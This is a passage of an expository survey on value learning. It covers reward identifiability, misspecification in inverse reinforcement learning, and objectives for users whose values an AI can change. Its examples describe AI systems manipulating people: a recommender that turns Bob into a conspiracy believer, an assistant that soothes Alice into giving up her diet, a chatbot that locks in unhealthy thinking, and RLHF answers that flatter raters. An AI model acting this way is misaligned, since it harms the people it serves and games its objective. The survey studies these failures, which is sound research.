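If β = 1, choosing A 73 percent of the time implies a gap of about 1. If β = 2, the person chooses more reliably, so the same percentage implies a gap of about 0.5. The choices cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the product of β and the gap. The difference doesn't affect this person's own decision, since A is better either way, but it would matter if an assistant had to weigh this preference against somebody else's.

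Now suppose that the person was filling in a form on which A was already ticked, and that being the default attracts them as much as an extra 1.5 of value would. With β = 1, the gap plus 1.5 must equal 1, so the gap is −0.5 and the person prefers B. A learner that ignores the default infers that they prefer A, and data from more forms like this one would reduce its uncertainty without correcting the error.

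Changing which box is ticked, if any, would expose this error. The person would pick A 38 percent of the time with neither box ticked and only 12 percent with B ticked, whereas the learner would predict 73 percent in every case. But this experiment measures only how strongly a ticked box influences the person. If they skip over ticked boxes without reading them, the influence is a mistake, and an assistant filling in the form for them should choose B. If they like to follow the form designer's recommendation, the influence is part of what they value, and the assistant should leave A ticked. Both explanations predict the same choices on every version of the form.

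The question here is one of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the person's reward function.

### Reward functions and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a general treatment of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, and a learner's human model is an attempt to describe the planner. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π.

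The learner in their analysis already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, including what they would say if asked, so further observation can teach it nothing.

Even this learner cannot rule out any reward function. For any R, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result means that behaviour restricts R only when combined with assumptions about p.

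They also use an earlier theorem to show how much a machine can lose when it doesn't know the reward function. For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, choosing the worse one loses 2 compared with choosing the better one. A machine that doesn't know which is which can choose at random and lose 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

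Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity. Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number is harmless because the best policy stays the same. Other reward functions fit the same behaviour in one environment, but the learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in many environments. The ambiguity that comes from irrationality, however, can remain no matter how many environments the learner observes.

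Consider someone who often drinks coffee late in the evening, sleeps badly, and says the next morning that it was a mistake. Most people would say that this person values sleep and gives in to temptation. Three extreme readings fit the same behaviour:

| Reading | What the person values | How they act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Exactly what they do, including the coffee, the bad night and the complaint | They always take the best action |
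| Exactly anti-rational | The opposite of everything they do | They always take the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | They would act this way whatever they valued |

In the first reading, R is 1 whenever the person does what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following π then gives the maximum reward at every step, so the person looks perfectly rational. The second reading reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner. The third combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that ignores its input.

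Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a less extreme case. A simple agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. One could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. One could also say that it always wanted to press the second button and the switch frees it from an unwelcome obligation, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. The agent's entire program is this pattern of button-pressing, which supports none of these interpretations over the others.

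### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind are usually harmless in practice, because learners can favour simple explanations. Past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but a theory in which it keeps rising is simpler than one in which it stops tonight. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether favouring simplicity would also pick out the right planner and reward function. They measured the complexity of each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

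Every compatible pair has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three extreme readings come close to this minimum, because each needs only a description of π and a line or two of code. The ordinary reading of the coffee drinker contains more, because how far the person's action falls short of the best one by their own values depends on the situation. This shortfall is the same everywhere in the extreme readings (0 in the rational and indifferent ones, 1 in the anti-rational one), but in the ordinary reading it is large for the late coffee and perhaps zero for breakfast. Unless a short program can compute this pattern from π alone, the ordinary reading is more complicated than the extreme ones.

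Simplicity also fails to distinguish any reading of a person's behaviour from its opposite. In the opposite reading, every value in the reward function has its sign flipped, and the planner flips the signs back before it acts. This adds only two minus signs to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged, but it implies that the person values bad sleep.

A preference for simplicity helps in choosing between theories of the sunrise because those theories make different predictions about tomorrow. Compatible pairs make the same predictions about everything the person will ever do, and differ only in which parts of that behaviour would be mistakes.

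The complexity argument is less exact than the theorem about arbitrary reward functions. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't happen in reasonable languages, and call their results semi-formal. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the techniques machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models, though Shah thinks those would probably fail too.

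One commenter on Armstrong's post thought that everyday observation was enough to rule out the extreme readings. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. Armstrong replied that any one wrong reward function is easy to reject, but that very many of them are simpler than the right one, and rejecting them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. The commenter answered that each such test rules out a large group of wrong reward functions at once, and the two never agreed on whether a few tests would be enough. The sandwich is evidence against the anti-rational reading only for someone who already makes the assumption about values, however obvious, that people would rather not be stabbed.

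A comment on another post, *Reward learning summary*, suggests a more systematic test, which scores each planner by how much reward it would earn on average for a randomly chosen reward function and gives high-scoring planners more prior probability. This would make planners that ignore or reverse the person's values less probable. But the perfectly rational planner would score highest, and assuming that planner means interpreting every mistake as a preference.

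### The easy version of the problem

Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by asking what value learning is for. He assumed that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little headway on even this simplified problem.

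A system that only has to match an expert can imitate them, and a more accurate model of the expert is always an improvement. To do better than the person, a system has to depart from what they would do, and predictive accuracy doesn't show where. A perfect imitation of the coffee drinker would order the coffee. To improve on that, the system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and which parts to keep. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

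Ordinary machine learning cannot supply this account of people's mistakes, because it improves a model by comparing its predictions with people's actual behaviour, which includes those mistakes. The account is also unlikely to be short. Christiano argued that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes, and that describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises might be reproductive success, but people who ask what someone values are not looking for that answer. Advances in cognitive science might only show that the question has no definite answer.

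This is the criticism that Christiano kept apart from Armstrong's charge of rigging.

### How wrong a human model can be

If a nearly correct human model always led to nearly correct values, designers could keep improving the model until the remaining error stopped mattering. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors the standard models tolerate. The learner has unlimited data on a person's behaviour, g(R*), where R* is the person's true reward function and g describes how the person acts on it. The learner assumes a different model, f, and settles on a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). The error is tolerable if R is close enough to R*.

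They used two standards of closeness. The looser requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot reach the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

| The learner assumes the person is | Errors tolerated if the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
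|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β, and nothing else |

The opening example fits this pattern. A wrong β changed the size of the gap but not its sign. The default violated the condition in the middle column because the person picked the worse option more often than the better one.

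Both models also rely on a discount factor γ for later rewards and on the probabilities T of each next state. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either one can prevent an exact match, but they expected a small error to do little damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the damage from a small error is not guaranteed to be small.

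#### Potential shaping

The reason lies in changes to a reward function that leave behaviour untouched. One of these is *potential shaping*. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In effect, the person gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of action these gains and losses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. We therefore cannot tell from a person's behaviour whether their reward function contains such terms.

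The cancellation works only at the right discount factor. Suppose a café has a potential of 1,000, everywhere else has 0, and the learner assumes γ = 0.91. Entering the café adds a bonus of 910. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 1,000, which is discounted to 910 and cancels the bonus. If the person's real discount factor is 0.90, the penalty is discounted to 900, so going through the café yields a net gain of 10. A person who prefers to walk through the park by a margin of 1 would then appear to prefer the café by 9. The learner's data cannot exclude this reward function, because it fits the behaviour perfectly at 0.91. Since the potential can be arbitrarily large, it can magnify any difference between the discount factors, however small.

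Errors about T have a similar effect. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the true probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, respectively, the same change raises the expected reward by 20.

Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. They proved that a learner whose γ is even slightly wrong cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 from the true one, provided that actions affect what happens next. The same is true if T is wrong. Both results apply to every human model whose predictions stay the same under the corresponding hidden change. These include the optimal and Boltzmann models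 and most others that discount at a constant rate. Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so designers are unlikely to get γ exactly right.

A third theorem covers models that turn similar reward functions into similar behaviour, as the Boltzmann model does. With such a model, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead the learner to a reward function almost as wrong as the exact reverse of the true one. For example, if a person who picks A over B 50.1 percent of the time is recorded as picking it 49.9 percent of the time, the learner will infer that they prefer B. This is less alarming than it sounds, because someone so close to indifference loses little by their own standards if the learner reverses their preference.

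#### What the theorems leave open

These results concern guarantees, so they show that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is typical. A learner that favours modest reward functions would not choose one with a potential of 1,000 without a reason. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate reward functions might remove the harmful cases, but the designers would have to be sure that the restricted set still contained the true one.

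The effect of a wrong discount factor also depends on how designers use the learned reward function. Under the optimal or Boltzmann model, a learner that infers the reward function with the wrong discount factor still finds the best policy for the person if it plans with that same factor in the environment where it observed them, because the two errors cancel out. The result can be wrong when designers treat the learned reward function as a description of the person's values and use it with another discount factor or in another environment. But such reuse is a large part of the reason for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper found that none of the standard models guarantees a successful transfer to a different discount factor γ or transition function T, even when the human model is exactly right.

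Researchers have tried to make human models more accurate, for example by including risk aversion or people's tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect such work to reduce the error but never remove it, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Experiments with simulated and real users are needed to determine how much damage typical errors do.

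### Adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the learner *normative assumptions*, which distinguish between pairs that produce the same behaviour. In their example, someone at a spelling bee gets a word wrong, curses, calls themselves an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. Behaviour alone gives no evidence of what this person wanted. But if the learner assumes that embarrassed people have usually failed to get what they wanted, it can conclude that this person wanted to spell the word correctly. Once the learner has a few such assumptions, a preference for simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to assume that embarrassment means much the same thing on most occasions.

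People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, but turning that agreement into rules is harder. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann warn against building a machine that simply minimises embarrassment, because it could do so by keeping people away from spelling bees.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for self-defeating behaviour. Suppose someone trades tokens A and E for B, then B for C, then C for A. They have their A back but have lost the E. If they later give up an A for ten Es, they evidently value Es, so the earlier trades look like a mistake. The commenter pointed out that this conclusion also requires assuming that the person doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

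The theorem still applies to this approach. By definition, observing behaviour cannot confirm a normative assumption, so somebody has to choose the assumptions and take responsibility for them.

The dispute over drugs and propaganda involves the same choice. If a machine's intervention changes how a person acts, the new behaviour fits both a rational person with a compound reward function and a person whose values are unchanged but whose planner no longer follows them. On the second reading, Armstrong and Mindermann say the machine has *overridden* the person, meaning it has put them in a situation where their behaviour serves their own values badly. Overriding can also work in the other direction. Real people pursue their values imperfectly, so a machine that knew a person's true reward function and only maximised it would have a reason to take control and make them pursue their values perfectly.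 Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

### Drawing on several types of feedback

Another reply is to collect more than one kind of evidence. An assistant unsure about the ticked box could remove the tick, offer the choice again with B ticked, or ask the person which option they want. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other sources of data. In a later synthesis, they cite work proving that observations from several environments can make a reward function less ambiguous when the human model is right.

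Combining different kinds of feedback helps most when their errors have different causes. A default option on a form may influence someone's choice without affecting what they say in an interview, while the wish to seem sensible may affect only their interview answers. If the choice and the interview disagree, that shows that one of the learner's human models is wrong. To determine which one, the learner also needs an estimate of how reliable each kind of evidence is.

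In a discussion under Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposed that a machine should first learn how people want their lives to go, then give them a safe environment in which to think, and learn their full values only from the lives they would choose. Shah replied that this proposal also contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah considered this model better than most and thought it might work. However, the commenter admitted that they were almost certainly mistaken about how their own life should go.

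Statements are behaviour too, and the complete policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes every answer the person would give to every question. So although more kinds of feedback can correct particular errors in a human model, the learner still needs an assumption that connects at least one kind to the person's values.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The remaining reply is to attempt less. Shah's *Value Learning*, a series of posts by several writers, distinguishes two aims. One, *ambitious value learning*, is to learn an explicit function that captures what people care about, so that a machine optimising it can do better for them than they could do for themselves. To examine whether this is possible even in principle, Shah assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and access to any data, including how a person would react in a simulated world with false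 memories of their life so far. The series presents Armstrong's and Christiano's arguments as reasons to doubt that even this is enough.

*Narrow value learning*, as Shah defines it in *What is narrow value learning?*, produces the behaviour people want within a limited domain and is not expected to work in unfamiliar situations. Imitation is its simplest form. Another reason Shah gives for preferring narrow value learning is that people have not yet developed standards for judging situations nobody has encountered, so an ambitious learner may have no standards to learn for those situations.

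*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an earlier essay by Christiano, distinguishes systems by how far they try to trace a person's reasons, whereas Shah's distinction concerns the range of situations. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. It might choose quite different intermediate steps from those the person would have chosen. A narrow system learns the intermediate goals themselves, such as scheduling an appointment.

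A narrow task reduces the earlier difficulties but does not remove them. On a familiar route or in a scheduling task, people act close to rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano granted that value learning already works in such cases, and gave driving from one place to another as an example. A system that stays in the environment where it learned also avoids the transfers for which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee. But the form with the ticked box is a very narrow task, and a learner that ignored the default still inferred the opposite of the person's preference.

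This approach limits what the system can do. Christiano doubted that it would extend to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences spread well beyond any one domain and people's own decisions are a poor guide. Intermediate goals also go out of date. A person who wanted an appointment on Tuesday may not want it after the meeting is cancelled, and a system that has learned only that the person wanted the appointment cannot work this out. It has to keep asking the person for feedback, and each time it may affect what the person says or wants.

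## Theory: values that change during the interaction

An assistant that keeps asking a person for feedback may change what the person wants as well as what they say. CIRL leaves this out by fixing θ before play begins. The defence of CIRL against the charge of rigging relied on this assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops it.

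They begin with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If her values have changed in between, an assistant built to serve them needs a rule for choosing between her earlier and later values.

The choice is harder if the assistant helped cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than constant encouragement to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she returns to her old meals, and she is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

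### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), which consists of:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- Θ, the set of reward parameters the person could come to have;
- A, the machine's actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter, given the present ones and the action;
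- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each θ in Θ.

The machine's actions can now alter θ. Each θ can also evaluate every step, including steps when the person has a different θ. For example, on the first day Alice has a view about how the assistant should treat her on the day she asks for fast food.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every θ and how each leads to the next, so any remaining difficulty is not due to poor data or a wrong human model. They let θ cover beliefs and moods as well as values, because current learning methods can't separate them. They prefer not to say that someone's reward function has changed when that person stops wanting breakfast because they have just eaten it.

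A policy is optimal for θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. The designers then have to decide whose evaluation counts at each step, and that decision also determines which kinds of influence the machine will treat as worthwhile.

Including θ in the state does not avoid this problem. Carroll and colleagues proved that any way of scoring whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function, provided that the state records the history. Armstrong used the same technique for compound rewards. But the rewriting works for every way of scoring, so it does not help in choosing one.

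### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural values | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's influenced values | +100 | −100 |

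The process is normatively ambiguous because his natural values imply that the system should never show him this content, even if he has become a believer, while his influenced values imply that it should always show it.

Now suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given according to the values he has at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising it. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a total of 10H. Showing the content every time gives −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing the content is better over three, by 100 to 30, and the gap grows with each further step.

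Every rating in this example is sincere, and the system interprets each one correctly. A better human model would not help, because the fault is in the objective.

Carroll and colleagues point out that, even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a believer requires adding up satisfaction over time and assuming that 100 means the same to both Bobs. Philosophers and economists dispute both steps. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later gains, but the believer could then inflate his own figures, and the escalation would have no end.

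Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0 under the person's original values, while under the influenced values they score 25 and 20. Inaction is better by 5 in both cases. Over three steps, however, inaction earns 15, whereas influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes the person because the changed person scores both options higher. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

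Bob's numbers also fit a case in which influence seems welcome. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Her table is the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced". Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone cannot get both answers from any rule that uses only the numbers. Designers could add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in practice.

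### Locking in the values a person started with

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the person's initial values, so that the system gains nothing by changing them to values that give higher scores. If Bob starts with his natural values, the system does not influence him.

If Bob is already a believer when the system starts interacting with him, it shows him conspiracy content indefinitely. If he loses interest by chance, the system draws him back, because his initial values assign −100 to leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In another of their examples, developers fit a reward model to Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, and then train the chatbot to maximise that reward over long conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them without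 it. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because Charlie will express the same values again if the chatbot has preserved them.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a related problem in a model of a whole population, where tying AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered overall utility. Updating the systems' estimates of those preferences faster might offset some of the loss. The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should weigh the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. A system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the values of future selves.

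Pettigrew's proposal does not specify the weights. Suppose the recommender gives weight w to Bob's natural values and 1 − w to his influenced ones. Each showing of the content is then worth 100 − 200w, and each step of inaction is worth 110w − 100. Influencing Bob scores higher whenever w is below about 0.65, so a recommender that weighted both sets of values equally would still turn him into a believer. The threshold also depends on the scale of each Bob's ratings, so the weights have no clear meaning unless the two scales are comparable.

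Maximising a person's initial values can even lead the machine to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial values persuades him to become a poet. He hates the life, which he now rates at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by the ambition he no longer has.

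### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. By their definition, a machine influences someone if it changes the probabilities of how their values will develop, compared with doing nothing. Side effects count, even if the machine gains nothing from them.

The table applies each objective to Bob (who starts with his natural values), Derek, and a website's reader. The website can offer the reader news or clickbait. The reader enjoys clickbait more at first, but then becomes disillusioned with the site and gets less from it.

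| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Inaction | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Myopic reward | The same, but ignoring all later steps | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influence | Influence | News |
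| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Inaction | Inaction | News |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the values the person could reach | Inaction | Inaction | News |

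The first four use values that the person actually has at some point. Final reward leaves the machine freest to influence people, because it ignores any objection they had beforehand. In Bob's case, the best choice under final reward is to influence him even when there is only one step, since after one piece of conspiracy content he scores it at +100, while leaving him alone earns 10. The machine has changed the values he judges by, which weakens the usual argument for final reward, that people judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to standard RLHF for language models, in which people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters a rater or hides its faults may therefore score well.

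Two objectives depend on how the person would have developed without the machine. Natural-shifts reward allows for ordinary growth, unlike initial reward, but it doesn't support helping anyone develop beyond that. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. The constrained version prevents influence by definition. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this version.

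Privileged reward covers proposals to serve an idealised self, such as the person someone would be if they knew more and thought faster. It works if the designers choose the right values, but choosing them was the original problem. Even if they choose correctly, the person may move away from those values. For example, if the designers privilege Derek's ambition, the assistant still makes him lose that ambition.

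*ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, requires a policy π to be at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. From the policies that pass, it takes one that no other passing policy beats for some θ without losing for another. Beneficial influence is possible under this rule. In their example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor considers staying stuck to be the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But for Bob, Derek and Diana only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where nothing else passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

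In the example of the website reader, the results for natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD also depend on what counts as inaction, since the website must show something. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default and call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The comparison with existing training methods is also loose, because it assumes that the system can work out the person's θ from what it observes, that different people's values change in the same ways, and that training covers enough cases. Without these assumptions, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people at many moments, and so amounts to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

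### What a shorter horizon changes

Bob was safe when the system counted reward over only two steps, which suggests training systems with a shorter *horizon*, the number of steps whose reward counts. Carroll and colleagues found that shortening the horizon can affect influence in several ways.

Some influence takes time, so a system whose training covers three steps cannot learn a form of persuasion that needs ten. Other influence is possible immediately but raises reward only later, as with Bob, so it is not worthwhile over a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues proved a result for simple cases in which the person has two possible sets of values, every outcome is certain, and the change in values is permanent. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than the machine could get without it, then every optimal policy will change the person's values when the horizon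 is long enough.

Planning over a short horizon can also miss the downsides of influence. The website that plans only one step ahead always offers clickbait to a reader who still trusts it, whereas one that plans further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

The effects can combine. In one example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Changing the person's values takes two steps, so this influence is impossible with a horizon of 1. With a horizon of 2 to 5 steps, it is possible but gives less total reward than leaving the person alone. It is the best policy from 6 to 15 steps, and from 16 onwards it again gives less. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 for safety would therefore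 make influence the best policy. A real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds, so lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might create an incentive to encourage addiction.

A system's effective horizon, meaning how far ahead it optimises, is also hard to determine. Suppose a recommender chooses only the next video, but picks the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the latest data. Each round of retraining improves the policy as a step of reinforcement learning would. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour is stable, the system ends up with the best policy for the whole session, so its effective horizon is the period its predictions cover.

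### Alice's two requests under rival accounts

Choosing among the eight objectives depends partly on what Alice's values are, and researchers disagree about that.

#### Fixed values that feedback reveals

CIRL and most other value learning methods assume that Alice's values stay the same throughout. Both of her requests are then evidence about the same θ, which includes her interest in her health and her enjoyment of food. The assistant should refuse the fast food if the second request is a lapse, and order it if she has discovered that the diet makes her miserable. Her first request is unusually good evidence that the second is a lapse, because in it she predicted the second and said how to treat it. But people also make rules for themselves that they later have good reason to drop.

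The main attraction of this account is that an assistant with the right human model has no reason to soothe Alice's worries to get a θ that is easier to satisfy, though it might still manipulate her for other reasons. But if soothing her does change what she values, the assistant can't represent that change and will treat her later contentment as evidence of what she wanted all along.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could recover such fixed values even if they exist. The designers would need either a human model that accounts for every bias and change of mind, or answers that Alice gives in ideal conditions, when she is fully informed and perfectly calm.

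*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how the change came about. If Alice first asked for the diet without considering what it involved, and changed her mind after thinking it through, the assistant should follow the later request. If she made the later request without considering information she had weighed before, the assistant might ignore that request. If her preferences are still forming, it should keep presenting choices until they settle. This test is sensible, but it assumes that the assistant's questions don't influence her preferences.

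#### Values built in the exchange

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment*, based on research in psychology and economics, that people form many preferences while answering questions, so the questions can influence those preferences. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures give the same information. On this view, Alice may have had no settled preference between health and fast food for the assistant to discover, and its menus and reminders help to create one.

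Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Alice's craving belongs to one layer and her diet to another, so the two requests can conflict without any change in her values. They keep the machine's actions separate from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options, because designers and institutions control the latter. The machine then pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

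- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would object, looking back at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the machine shifts the person's preferences.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making the person's factual errors worse.
- *Empowerment* favours keeping the person's options open when the machine is unsure what they want.

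An assistant that told Alice fast food was harmless would break the fourth constraint, but one that soothed her without saying anything false might satisfy it. The first constraint would not stop that assistant either, because persuading Alice to care less about her health removes the conflict as effectively as helping her keep to the diet. The second would not stop it because the judge is Alice after the assistant has soothed her, which is the same weakness that final reward has.

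That leaves bounded influence to do most of the work. With θ_t for the person's preferences at time t, it compares the machine's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance. Both Δ(t) at each step and its sum over time must stay below set limits. Because the formula compares averages, an assistant that made Alice obsessed with dieting half the time and careless about food the other half could pass. It is the same loophole that the chess-playing agent found in unriggable learning.

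Kanwal and Tran explicitly leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to settle. They criticise ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction, and suggest that the right baseline in education might be a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For example, if Alice's liking for fast food were an addiction, a tight limit on influence would protect the addiction.

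#### Values with no common scale

A third group of critics objects to reward functions because they put all options in one order. Some values, they argue, have no common measure that would allow this. Options that can't be compared for this reason are *incommensurable*, which is different from being equally good. Suppose Alice rates a salad at 5 for health and 1 for pleasure, and a burger at 1 and 5. If she were indifferent between them, raising the burger's pleasure rating to 6 would make her prefer it, but if health and pleasure are incommensurable, she would be as torn as before.

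The usual data cannot record that a person finds two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for AI training generally have to prefer one. Forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look unreliable. An assistant that saw Alice pick the salad on some days and the burger on others would infer that she slightly prefers one and chooses noisily. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) likewise argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values where the person has no preference.

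*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies the objection directly to assistance games. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that the person has none. The same difficulty arises between Bob's two selves, and real-time reward simply adds their ratings together.

One response is to keep a separate score for each value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* says an assistance game would then need payoffs with several components. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still pick one action, so it needs hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time. Adding preferences about how to resolve conflicts does not solve this problem, because those preferences are values too and can also conflict. Alice's first instruction was a preference of this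 kind, and her second request overrode it. Updating the assistant more often only replaces one fixed picture of her values with a newer one.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning the machine with the norms that suit its social role instead. Under such norms, a good dietitian's assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction and then respect her decision. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that these norms can also be incommensurable. In Alice's case, the duty to protect her health conflicts with the duty to respect her choice.

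This objection is strongest against the idea that enough data would reveal one correct trade-off. An assistant could still behave acceptably. Spizzirri allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited, supervised tool, and a meal-ordering assistant may be one. Asking Alice takes little effort, but her answer reflects her values at that moment and so favours them over her earlier ones.

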